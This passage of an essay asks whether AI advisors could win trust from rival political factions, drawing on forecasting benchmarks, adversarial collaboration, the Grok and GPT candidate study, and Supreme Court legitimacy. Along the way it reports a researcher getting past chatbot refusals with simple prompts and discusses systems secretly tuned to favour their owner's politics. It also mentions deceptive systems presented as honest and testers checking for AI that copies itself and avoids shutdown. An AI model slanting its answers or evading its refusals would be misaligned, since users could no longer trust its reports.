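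Cancelling questions can also change the measured tilt. Removing nine questions that had a forecast of 0.6 and resolved no from the table would lower it from 0.08 to 0.03. Metaculus annulled about the same proportion of questions in its tournament.

Human forecasts can also be accurate overall but biased on particular subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some high-stakes areas. An advisor that learned from such forecasts could pick up the same bias.

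### How good AI forecasters are now

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test the institute runs. The best system came from a company called Cassi AI, and the others included entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, gets forecasts from several models and uses another model to combine them. It was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

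ForecastBench adjusts Brier scores for question difficulty and converts them to a scale on which always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasting scores 100. According to Harford, by October superforecasters had 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and general-purpose models a little over 61.

The comparison is indirect because the superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024 and the AI systems are answering different ones now. The result therefore depends on the adjustment for difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that this adjustment gets less reliable with time, and that its results fit parity between the two groups better than an AI lead. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but had not published a result by early December.

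Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that the superforecasters had worked largely alone, without the discussion and updating that normally make them more accurate. It also criticized the questions. One "market" question was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which governments have little need to know. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, a forecaster adds that with enough AI entries, one will eventually beat the human score by luck. The company has an obvious commercial interest, but these criticisms are fair. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* objected instead that the test is unfair to the AI, because it compares a single AI with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than any one member.

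For two factions, the most serious criticism is that AI systems may be copying market prices. For each market question, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that in an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994 and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

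Dominus calculated that anyone who submitted the price shown would score 70.9 on market questions. Of 527 AI and human entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of comparisons. The two that came closest to beating it were Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who also saw the prices. ForecastBench's own basic models, which lack the search tools of the leading systems, scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Two good forecasters will often agree, so a forecast that resembles the price may not have been copied from it. Most of what legislators ask about has no market price, so the parties should score the advisor separately on questions where it had no price to consult.

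The same analysis found that the superforecasters' published market score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed. The scale had shifted because newer questions were harder. In politics, one side would present such a fall as evidence of worse forecasting. The factions should publish every forecast and outcome so that anyone can recalculate the scores.

In July the *Financial Times* compared how well an AI system, the market and superforecasters predicted the US central bank's interest rate decisions. Good Judgment reports that the AI did as well as the market but relied heavily on market prices, while the superforecasters beat both.

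Metaculus asks professional forecasters and AI systems the same questions at about the same time, and hides the professionals' answers from the AIs. Its score for each yes/no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the AI team's probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability. In the second quarter of 2025 the AI team averaged −20, meaning it gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an average of −0.26 for summer 2026, or about 0.3% less. That difference is far too small to be statistically significant, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI.

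*Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported in September that an AI had also won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. One forecaster had written a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He changed his mind in August, when AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville discloses in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that he works with one of the companies that build these systems.

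In comparisons on short-term questions, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. None of these comparisons measured directional error, so a suspicious faction can't use them to learn whether the remaining errors favour its opponents. The factions could find out from the forecasts that ForecastBench publishes if each side labelled a few hundred political questions according to which faction the outcome suited.

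### Whether a good record wins trust

Tetlock started collecting experts' predictions in the 1980s because respected analysts disagreed so deeply about the Cold War. As Harford retells it, Tetlock reported in his 2005 book that specialists did barely better than dart-throwing chimps. Some experts had told him beforehand how much a given outcome should change their minds. When they turned out to be wrong, they typically changed their minds much less than they had promised, saying that they had almost been right or that events would soon prove them right.

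Party leaders have more to lose than academics, so they will probably make similar excuses for ignoring an advisor's record. It would help if each party wrote down beforehand what record would persuade it. For example, a party could promise to treat the advisor as even-handed if its directional error was within 0.05 of zero after 1,300 questions. Even then, the party might explain the result away, as Tetlock's experts did.

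Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes later found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. They studied people who made forecasts themselves, and reading an AI's forecasts may not have the same effect. Each party could have its staff forecast the same questions as the advisor before seeing its answers. If the advisor's forecasts were more accurate than the staff's over a year, the party would have a selfish reason to listen to it.

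Experiments on how people choose advisors are moderately encouraging, because people seem to care about calibration when they can see it. In 2007 Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues asked people to judge witnesses, some of whom turned out to have made a mistake. Witnesses who had been confident about the mistaken point lost more credibility than those who had admitted being unsure of it.

In 2013 Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun found that confident advisors lost credibility once people learned they were inaccurate. When information about accuracy was missing or cost money, confident advisors were more persuasive whether or not they were right. People were also less interested in buying a confident advisor's record. Few voters will look for an advisor's directional error, so the operator should put a short version of the record next to each forecast. But neither of their experiments tested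 partisan advice, where people have another motive to ignore a record.

People can badly misread a forecaster's public record, as the 2016 presidential election shows. Nate Silver's website FiveThirtyEight gave Donald Trump a 29% chance of winning, while HuffPost gave him about 2%. By the Brier score, FiveThirtyEight's error was 0.50 and HuffPost's was 0.96. Many people nevertheless remembered 2016 as the year all the forecasters were wrong. An event with a 29% chance happens fairly often, and a single election can't show whether 29% was too low.

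Silver already had a good record, having picked the winner in all 50 states in 2012. Many liberals were delighted, while some conservatives accused him of bias and one website "unskewed" the polls until they favoured Mitt Romney. Three days before the 2016 election, HuffPost published an article accusing Silver of skewing the polls towards Trump. His success in 2012 didn't protect him from suspicion on the left when his forecast was unwelcome there.

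Gabriel Madson and Sunshine Hillygus found in experiments that people also judge a poll to be more credible when its results agree with their views. Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes found that many people misunderstand a candidate's chance of winning, and that seeing it made them more certain of the result than seeing a projected share of the vote did. An advisor's forecasts should therefore come with a plain statement of how often such forecasts fail, for example "of the last 50 events we gave about a 70% chance, 16 did not happen".

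A long record may be more useful with party professionals than with loyal voters, because the professionals need to know whether they are about to lose. But Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks it is hard to convince even politicians to take forecasts seriously.

### From questions that resolve to questions that matter

Most questions in a forecasting record resolve within months, but many political arguments are about the next decade. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term dangers such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at about 1%, and the median expert put it at about 6%. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later scored both groups on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025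 and found them about equally accurate. The short-term record therefore gave no reason to prefer either group's view of the long term.

Skill may not carry over between subjects either. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions about AI written in 2021. The technical predictions held up, but most of those about politics, geopolitics and culture didn't. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* warns that scores on mixed sets of questions can exaggerate how ready AI is for specialised work. A good record on sport and share prices therefore doesn't show that an advisor can forecast employment.

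A good record can also become a poor guide to future accuracy when the world changes. Top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, according to Alexander. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year, and it solved one within months.

Forecasting the effects of a bill is harder still. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters. They hoped to measure this better within a few months.

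A causal question requires holding the economy fixed. The advisor could do this by forecasting employment with and without the minimum wage bill under many combinations of circumstances, such as boom or slump and high or low inflation. Ten yes/no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a panel of people but manageable for an AI. At least one company does something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works. The method fails if the forecaster leaves out a circumstance that matters.

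Researchers can't rerun the American economy to check the answers, so the institute is using *Freeciv*, a computer game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it many times to see what the decision caused. Success in the game would show that an AI understands the difference between a conditional and a causal question. It would be much weaker evidence of whether the AI knows how employers react to higher wages.

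For the minimum wage, the usefulness of a record depends on the question:

| Question | When it resolves | What a good record on short-term questions adds |
|---|---|---|
| What will unemployment be next month? | In weeks | A lot, if the record includes similar questions |
| How will jobs compare across a state border two years after one state raises its minimum wage? | In two years | Some, but the parties will have few past cases to score |
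| How many Americans will have a job in four years? | In four years | A little, since an unexpected recession would swamp the forecast |
| How many jobs would the federal bill eliminate? | Never directly | Very little without evidence from similar wage increases |

The operator should print a separate record for each of these kinds of question, and write "none" where no record exists. An advisor with 1,300 resolved forecasts but no scored causal ones might deserve both parties' trust when it forecasts next month's unemployment. They would still have to examine the advisor's evidence and reasoning on the bill.

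## Using adversarial collaboration and parallel systems on disputed facts

Two factions that disagree about how many jobs a minimum wage bill would eliminate can design a study together. They can also each have their own AI system estimate the number, then check whether the estimates agree. A good forecasting record is little help with such a question, because no event ever settles it.

### How opponents design a study together

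Researchers who disagree usually run separate studies and then attack each other's methods. In an adversarial collaboration they design one study together and agree beforehand which results would count for or against each of them. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman championed the method, and in 2001 he published rules for it with Barbara Mellers and Ralph Hertwig. On the minimum wage, two factions could proceed like this:

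1. Each side states its claim in words the other accepts. "The minimum wage kills jobs" might become "when a higher minimum raises affected workers' pay by 10%, their employment falls by at least 2% within two years".
2. Each side writes down which result would change its mind, and by how much.
3. An arbiter whom both sides chose runs the study, keeps the data and settles arguments about method.
4. Both sides sign one report. Anyone who still disagrees adds a dissent, within a word limit that they set at the start.

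Without the second step, the losing side can always discover afterwards that the study tested the wrong thing.

### What such studies have settled

Kahneman and Hertwig disagreed about a narrow question. In earlier experiments by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people read about Linda, a fictional former philosophy student who cared about discrimination, and many rated her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. She cannot be, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig argued that the error would disappear if researchers asked how many of 100 such women fit each description, and that some people had misunderstood the word "and". With Mellers as arbiter, the two ran joint experiments and found that asking for counts did not by itself eliminate the error, but they still interpreted the results differently.

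The Cogitate Consortium used adversarial collaboration to test two theories of consciousness and published the results in *Nature* in 2025. Integrated information theory ties consciousness mainly to the back of the brain, while global neuronal workspace theory gives the front a central role in broadcasting information to the rest. Supporters of both theories agreed on predictions in advance. Laboratories committed to neither theory then used three methods to record the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images such as faces, objects and letters.

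Each theory got an important prediction wrong. Integrated information theory had predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as an image was in view, but they didn't. Workspace theory had predicted a burst of activity at the front when the image vanished, but the researchers mostly didn't find one.

The dispute intensified after the consortium presented early results in 2023, when more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They complained that the press had treated the theory as a leading one and that the experiment hadn't tested its central claims. Other scientists, including some who doubted the theory, thought the label was unfair. Leading supporters of each theory continued to believe it.

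The complaint about central claims points to a weakness of the method. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from another adversarial collaboration on consciousness, explains that opponents look for experiments on which every theory makes a prediction, and may end up testing something peripheral to all of them. Some theories also need extra assumptions to predict the result of the chosen experiment, and if the prediction fails, their supporters can drop the assumptions and keep the theory. Two parties could similarly agree to study teenagers in one city because the data are good, then argue about whether the result applies to a national wage of $15.

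In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a project on a question closer to a political dispute. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. Most of the unworried group were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the two groups read, argued and made forecasts. The median unworried participant spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The main question was the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

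| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about AI | 25% | 20% |
| Not worried | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even the drop in the worried group's forecasts was partly due to outside events. Six of its members lowered their forecasts, and three of those six said this was because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

Members of each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the cause of the disagreement. They didn't expect it to end soon. They looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether testers would find an AI capable of copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair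 of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

The groups did learn where they disagreed. When asked about a wider range of harms over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or very low well-being, the unworried group gave a median probability of 30% and the worried group 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon disaster might come and how complete it would be. The unworried group tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the worried group reasoned from what has happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived.

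In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations what had happened to their beliefs. About 34% reported a shift, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave an answer too complicated to classify. One scholar said that people just open their minds a little wider. Nobody thought the results had favoured their opponent more, and five complained that their opponent hadn't moved far enough.

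The scholars were nevertheless enthusiastic. Most reported little or no conflict, most thought the work was better than their other research, and 27 of the 29 would do it again. But everyone who replied to Isch and colleagues came from a project that had been published or was close to it, so the method probably works less well than their replies suggest.

Stubbornness explains some, but not necessarily all, of this pattern. Suppose the left assigns a probability of 0.2 to the claim that the wage bill would eliminate more than a million jobs, and the right assigns it 0.8. Both agree that a study of counties along a state border would find a clear fall in employment with probability 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. The study finds a clear fall, and both sides apply Bayes' rule correctly.

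| | Left's belief | Right's belief | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any study | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| After a fall in the study described (0.7 against 0.3) | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| After a fall in a much stronger study (0.95 against 0.05) | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.16 |

With the weaker study, the left nearly doubles its estimate of the probability that the claim is true. That is as far as the evidence requires it to move, yet it still thinks the claim is probably false. Most minimum wage studies are of this weaker kind, so two factions can check whether each side moved as far as it had said it would, but they shouldn't judge a joint study by whether it produces agreement.

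### Putting an AI advisor through the same steps

An AI advisor could do much of the reading and summarising in this procedure. Each faction submits its best evidence, up to an agreed length, and the advisor writes a statement of each side's case, which that side's economists then correct. A faction could stall by rejecting every draft, so after two rounds the operator would publish the advisor's version with the faction's own version beside it.

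The factions can also test whether an objection to the summary is fair. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed an "ideological Turing test", which a person passes by arguing for an opposing view so well that its supporters mistake him for one of them. The operator could show 100 of a faction's supporters two summaries, one by the advisor and one by the faction's staff, and ask which came from their own side. If they can't tell, about 50 will choose correctly, with a usual margin of error of 10 either way. The supporters don't know which answer would help their party, so the result is hard to rig.

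An advisor that passes this test can state the case but may still give it too little weight. The forecasters who disagreed about AI show that people can understand an argument well without accepting it.

The factions can test how the advisor weighs evidence in a way that is impossible with a human expert. Before a new study's results come out, they freeze one version of the advisor and give it several mock reports of the study that are identical except for the result. Each report goes into a separate session, so the advisor never sees two of them together. The operator publishes all the answers before anyone knows the real result.

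For example, the advisor might start from the Congressional Budget Office's middle estimate, that a 10% rise in pay cuts affected workers' employment by 2.5%. If the new study is about as precise as all the earlier evidence together, the advisor should move about halfway towards its result. A mock report of no job losses should bring the estimate to about 1.25%, and a mock report of a 5% loss should bring it to about 3.75%. If the advisor moves to 3.75% after the report of a 5% loss but only to 2.2% after the report of no losses, both factions can see the difference and ask why before either knows which side it will hurt.

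When the real study arrives, the advisor's answer should be close to the one it gave for the most similar mock report. Tetlock's experts changed their views less than they had said they would. If a frozen advisor did the same, everyone could see it by comparing its two answers.

Politicians will be harder to work with than scholars. One of the most common pieces of advice that participants gave Isch and colleagues was to choose your adversary carefully, but a party can choose only its own representatives. When a camp's leading figures won't take part, Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting people on its edge, so a party might send a sympathetic economist instead of the person who wrote its wage policy. Junior researchers could analyse the data, since they have staked less on the answer.

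One arbiter in the survey also analysed the results without knowing which experimental condition was which, and others moved the two sides into separate email threads when tempers rose. The operator of an AI advisor could borrow the first idea by removing the names of authors and funders from each study before the advisor assesses it.

The scholars found adversarial collaborations slower to start than ordinary projects, and the argument about AI took eight weeks even though no one had to collect new data. So factions would probably reserve the full procedure for a few questions that come up year after year, such as how employment responds to wages.

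### One system for each side

In Shulman's alternative, the factions can work separately. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he imagined computer scientists of the left and of the right each training a model, or adapting an existing one, to predict the world accurately. Each side then examines its own model to find what the model represents as true, and asks it the disputed question. He expects the models to give the same answer because both learned to predict the same world.

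He compares this to geology. The world's religions have many incompatible creation stories, but scientists from all of them agree about when the dinosaurs lived. Someone who knows no geology can treat that agreement as evidence. A newspaper could likewise report what each interested party claims and add what the accuracy-trained systems say. In his Forethought essay, Finnveden treats this as one of two routes to the same goal. People of different politics can all check one central system, or they can each train their own and notice that the answers converge.

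With two systems, each party can also get bad news from a system of its own, which one shared advisor can't offer. If the left's system and the right's system agree on a disputed fact, one of them must have given an answer its owner didn't want.

Suppose each system has only a 0.5 chance of being honest. An honest system is right 90% of the time, and a dishonest one always gives the answer its owner prefers. Claim X, which the left prefers, is that the wage bill will not cost jobs. Its prior probability is 0.5.

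| What the systems report | Probability that X is true, if honest systems err independently | The same, if honest systems make identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both affirm X | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Both deny X | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| The left's affirms X and the right's denies it | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both factions can do this calculation and get the same result, even if neither trusts the other's engineers much. The systems would agree on only about half of such questions. Neither faction learns anything when the systems disagree in the expected direction.

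Agreement deals with the suspicion of partisan slant, but the last column shows that if honest systems share their errors, agreement gives no more assurance than a single honest system would. About one agreed answer in ten would then be wrong, and neither faction would have a reason to look for the mistake.

### Shared errors

Rival AI systems have a lot in common. Most developers train on much the same public text. Few parties could afford to train a large model from scratch, so most would probably adapt one of a handful of open-weight models, perhaps the same one. On the minimum wage, both systems would draw on the same published studies, so a flaw in that research would cause errors in both.

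Miyazaki and Hall tested five models from three competitors, OpenAI, Google and xAI, in the Japanese study where chatbots recommended the Communist Party to left-wing voters. They collected 36,300 answers about an eleven-party ballot, varying the voter's policy views and details such as gender and region. The rival companies' models leaned towards the same party, perhaps partly because of the sources they could access. An observer who saw only this agreement would have taken it for good evidence about which party suited those voters.

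A company's politics don't necessarily determine which sources its model uses, either. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced the web pages that five models used to answer questions about the 2026 Senate races, and found that Elon Musk's Grok often used *The New York Times*. If a conservative system and a liberal one both repeat the same *Times* report, their agreement adds little evidence that the report is true.

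The factions can measure how much their systems' errors overlap by testing both on settled questions. If each system is wrong on 20% of 300 yes/no questions and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 12. Among models tested as market judges, Kota found one that also failed on 77% of another's errors. With that much overlap, the factions' systems would both be wrong on about 46 questions. The closer the count is to 46, the weaker the evidence that an answer is right when the systems agree on it.

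The factions can also try to reduce the overlap between their systems. One side could have its system work from the raw wage surveys while the other's reads the published research, or both could withhold a famous disputed paper from their systems to see whether the answer depends on it. Neither system should learn from the other's output, and both should submit their answers at the same time.

### Tuning until the answer pleases

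The factions shouldn't trust agreement that comes from errors their systems share. The systems can also disagree without any basis in the evidence, because each faction is free to adjust its own.

The two sides' systems can diverge this way even if their engineers are honest. Suppose a sound training method gives estimates of job losses that average 1.4 million, with a standard deviation of 0.5 million, depending on details such as the mix of data. Each side trains ten versions, all about equally accurate on past questions. The right keeps the version with the largest estimate because it seems most realistic to them, and the left keeps the one with the smallest. On average, the right's system will report 2.2 million lost jobs and the left's 0.6 million.

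The remedy is for each faction to choose its version of the system before seeing that version's answer to the disputed question. Each faction would publish its training recipe and a cryptographic commitment to the finished system, and would choose among versions only by how accurately they forecast events whose outcomes are now known. It would also disclose how many versions it trained. The other side's engineers could then follow the recipe and check whether the resulting system gives a similar answer.

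Deliberate tuning is harder to stop. Shulman worries that people who would never buy a product advertised as propaganda may accept one that treats their politics or religion as known in advance to be right. Such a system would need what he calls "a contorted epistemology" to explain why it reasons differently about sensitive topics than about whether a piece of code will run. Examiners could therefore test for this tuning by giving the system two studies with the same design and flaws, one about the minimum wage and one about an uncontroversial topic such as fertiliser, and comparing how strictly it judges them.

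Shulman's best guess is that AI will bring people to agree on most questions of fact. He concedes that some people will build deceptive systems and claim to have followed the honest procedure, and that a bystander without technical help may not be able to tell these systems from honest ones. His proposal also relies on tools for reading what a model treats as true, and those tools aren't yet dependable.

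Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* argues against answering political bias by building alternative systems that are less "woke", and reports that the chatbots now appearing on conservative websites perform unevenly. This objection is fair for systems designed to have a political outlook, but it applies less to Shulman's proposal, in which both sides aim for accuracy and differ only in who does the work. Still, a party's donors may prefer to fund systems that share their politics.

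### Grok and GPT choose candidates

Shulman suggested Grok as an example of an AI that conservatives might believe about vaccines. Two weeks before the 2026 midterms, the research group Convovo, working with Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, compared Grok 4.7 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. At first sight, the result seems to be strong evidence against convergence.

Convovo asked each model which candidate to vote for in 479 races for Congress and governor, three times per race. The models could search the web, and the question told them to name one person and not to hedge. According to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026), the two models agreed in fewer than 10% of races. In *AI也有政黨傾向？*, 林 (2026) worked out the exact counts from the public data:

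| Out of 1,437 answers | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Chose the Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Chose someone else | 13 | 24 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |

Among answers that picked a major-party candidate, GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time. Those percentages are enough to explain the low agreement between the two models. If each had picked parties at random in those proportions, they would have agreed about 10% of the time.

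The study measured candidate recommendations, which depend on values as well as facts. To recommend a candidate, a model has to decide what matters, and the instruction not to hedge prevented it from leaving that decision to the voter. Suppose two systems agree on every fact about a race, including that one candidate supports a $15 minimum wage and that it would eliminate 1.4 million jobs and lift 0.9 million people out of poverty. If one system gives more weight to poverty and the other to jobs, they will recommend different candidates in race after race. In addition, no party had configured these models for accuracy and fixed them in advance, as Shulman's proposal would require.

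The study's findings about how the models did their research are more worrying. GPT more often looked up the candidates' positions on health care and abortion, while Grok looked up immigration, taxes, energy and crime. GPT relied mainly on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. Grok cited a conservative Christian voting guide in 39% of its answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. Begeek adds that GPT sometimes looked up the Democrat but not the Republican. Two systems that search this way could each report only true facts and still give their users very different pictures of a race.

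Convovo then switched off web search for 30 of the races. GPT still chose the Democrat in 24, but Grok refused to choose in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is largely in its weights, while Grok's depends on its searches and sources. Convovo found the same pattern across 479 races when it named the candidates and their parties but allowed no search. 林 reports that Grok refused all three times in 441 of those races, compared with 43 for GPT.

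Grok may also have been influenced by about 1,240 tokens (short pieces of text) in each request that the researchers hadn't written and couldn't see or remove. These may be harmless, but they could contain instructions. Factions comparing two systems would therefore have to control the standing instructions and give both systems the same documents before attributing a difference to the models. They would also have to test the product that people use, since the ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer Convovo's question. Parikh got past the refusals with simple prompts.

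### Comparing the systems on facts

A fair test of convergence would use questions with known answers. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) describes a suitable set. ISD asked models from six developers, including xAI and OpenAI, 15 questions such as when and where to vote, and five more in each state about past controversies or disputed claims. Election offices publish the answers to the first group, so a comparison can show whether two systems agree because both are right or because they share a mistake. The second group shows whether the systems still agree once a fact has become political.

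On the wage bill, the factions would ask both systems for the whole calculation instead of just the total. If the right's system estimates 2.2 million lost jobs and the left's 0.6 million, the engineers can compare the systems' figures for how many workers would be affected, how much their pay would rise, and how strongly employers would respond. They might find that only the third figure differs. They could then swap that figure between the systems and confirm that each produces the other's original total.

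The parties would then have a much smaller disagreement, stated in terms both systems use, which they could take to an arbiter for a joint study. If instead the systems differ because only one counts people who already earn slightly more than $15, the parties don't need a study. They only have to decide which workers the question was meant to cover.

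## Issuing judgments the losing side can accept, with evidence from courts

Even after two factions have narrowed a dispute to a single number, the advisor's judgment about that number will usually help one and hurt the other. A shared advisor needs the losing faction to accept the judgment even if it disagrees. Courts disappoint someone in almost every case, and most losers still comply. In December 2000 the US Supreme Court stopped a recount of votes in Florida, which ended Al Gore's chance of becoming president. Gore told the country that "while I strongly disagree with the court's decision, I accept it".

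### Fair procedures and unwelcome outcomes

The psychologist Tom Tyler attributes much of this acceptance to procedural justice, the belief that an authority reached its decision fairly. He argues that people judge this by whether they could put their case (voice), whether the authority applied the same rules to everyone (neutrality), whether it treated them with respect, and whether it seemed to be trying to do the right thing (trustworthy motives). For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about the police and courts, and 804 of them again a year later. Among those who had dealt with the police or courts, feeling fairly treated mattered more to their view of these authorities than getting the result they wanted.

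However, people who lose may decide that the procedure was unfair because they lost. To separate the effect of the procedure from the effect of losing, researchers have to change the procedure itself. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 500 articles on procedural fairness and found only 52 that had done this in an experiment, of which only three looked specifically at whether people accepted the decision.

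They then ran 28 experiments in Sweden. Most used imaginary decisions, but in some they gave school classes real money, about $290 on average, to spend on a celebration or donate to Doctors Without Borders. In one experiment, 312 adults read about a decision on whether to ban religious symbols in local schools. Either a referendum or expert officials had made the decision, and the result either matched the reader's preference or didn't. The effects below are on scales from 0 to 1.

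| Change | Effect on perceived fairness | Total effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| A referendum decides instead of experts | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| The person gets the result they wanted | 0.20 | 0.40 |

People saw the referendum as much fairer, but their acceptance of the decision rose only about a third as much. Getting the preferred result raised acceptance four times as much as the referendum did, and it also made the same procedure seem fairer. Across all the experiments, Esaiasson and colleagues estimated that the outcome had about twice the effect of the procedure. It rarely mattered whether experts or elected politicians made the decision, so an advisor probably can't win over the losing side through expertise alone.

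These results seriously challenge Tyler, but an honest advisor can't use the stronger effect, that of the outcome, because it could please the losing side only by changing its answer. In the Swedish example, the better procedure offset about a quarter of the effect of losing, and an advisor's operator can at least offer a good procedure every time.

How the losers react to a judgment also depends heavily on what they expected. Ståhl, Vermunt and Ellemers (2008), in *Reactions to Outgroup Authorities' Decisions*, argue from two experiments that expecting bias is key to how people react to decisions by another group's authority. If a party already thinks its opponents control the advisor, a polite hearing may do little good.

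A good procedure can also win acceptance for a decision that doesn't deserve it. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, some students could comment on their work targets only after the experimenter had set them. They still rated the process as fairer than did students who couldn't comment at all. An operator could collect a party's objections, ignore them and gain goodwill. The advisor should have to answer each side's main argument in writing, so that both parties can see whether the argument made any difference.

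### The Supreme Court after the 2022 abortion ruling

Gore's distinction matches the one political scientists draw between specific support, which is approval of what a court has been doing, and diffuse support, which is acceptance of its right to decide. In *Citizens, Courts, and Confirmations* (2009), James Gibson and Gregory Caldeira argue that Americans learn loyalty to the Supreme Court early and that judicial symbols, such as robes, reinforce it. Losers can then dislike a ruling without turning against the institution.

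In June 2022 the court ended the federal right to abortion, in a case known as *Dobbs*. Gallup's polls, as reported by Mahoning Matters, Bloomberg Law's *Partisan Gap in Public Views on Supreme Court Hits Record Level* (2025) and Gallup's *Supreme Court Job Approval Slumps to Record Low* (2026), show what happened to approval:

| Poll | Republicans who approve | Democrats who approve | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
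| September 2021 | 45% | 36% | 9 points |
| July 2022, after the ruling | 74% | 13% | 61 points |
| July 2025 | 75% | 11% | 64 points |
| July 2026 | 58% | 12% | 46 points |

The gap narrowed in 2026 because Republicans had also become unhappy with the court, which had ruled against President Trump on tariffs and birthright citizenship. Gallup thinks those rulings may explain the fall in approval. Stohr, in *Trump’s attacks fuel Supreme Court’s sinking public approval*, also blames the president's tirades after he lost. The polls can't separate the two explanations, but a party leader's reaction to losing a case probably matters to that party's voters. An agreement on a shared advisor should therefore cover what leaders may say about judgments that go against them.

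A more recent poll, by Marquette Law School in September 2026, found that 71% of Republicans and 19% of Democrats approved of the court, a gap of 52 points. *Marquette Law School Poll finds approval of United States Supreme Court declines* (Conway, 2026) reports that 75% of Democrats said the court had ruled for the Trump administration often or fairly often, compared with 46% of Republicans.

Acceptance of the court's authority fell too, although earlier research had suggested that unpopular rulings do it little harm. In *Do the Effects of Unpopular Supreme Court Rulings Linger?*, Gibson (2024) used three questions to measure support for the court as an institution. The share of adults who gave no supportive answers rose from 31.5% in July 2020 to 45.0% just after the ruling. It was 40.7% in February 2023, but that decrease wasn't statistically significant.

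But the parties seem to have disagreed much less about the court's authority than about its performance. In 2023 the correlation between identifying as Republican and supporting the institution was only 0.23, and it was no longer significant after Gibson controlled for other differences between people. Support for the rule of law predicted acceptance best. Gibson interviewed different people each time, so he couldn't track changes in individuals' views, and his data stop in early 2023. In the Marquette poll, 53% of adults favoured adding justices, which would let a president and Senate of one party change the court's majority. Some of the adults who favoured this may still accept the court's rulings for now.

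Somin (2026), in *New Survey Data on Public Perceptions of the Supreme Court*, points out that most of the court's major recent rulings have majority support, while opinion of the court itself is modestly negative. A new AI advisor would find it even harder to win approval because nobody grew up respecting it. Its first judgment against one faction on a question as charged as abortion could end the arrangement, so the factions should probably start with less divisive questions.

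### Judges that several parties have to approve

The US Senate has confirmed Supreme Court justices by simple majority since 2017, so a president whose party controls the Senate needs no votes from the other side. In Germany, each chamber of parliament elects half of the Federal Constitutional Court's 16 judges by a two-thirds majority, which normally forces government and opposition parties to agree on names. The judges serve a single 12-year term.

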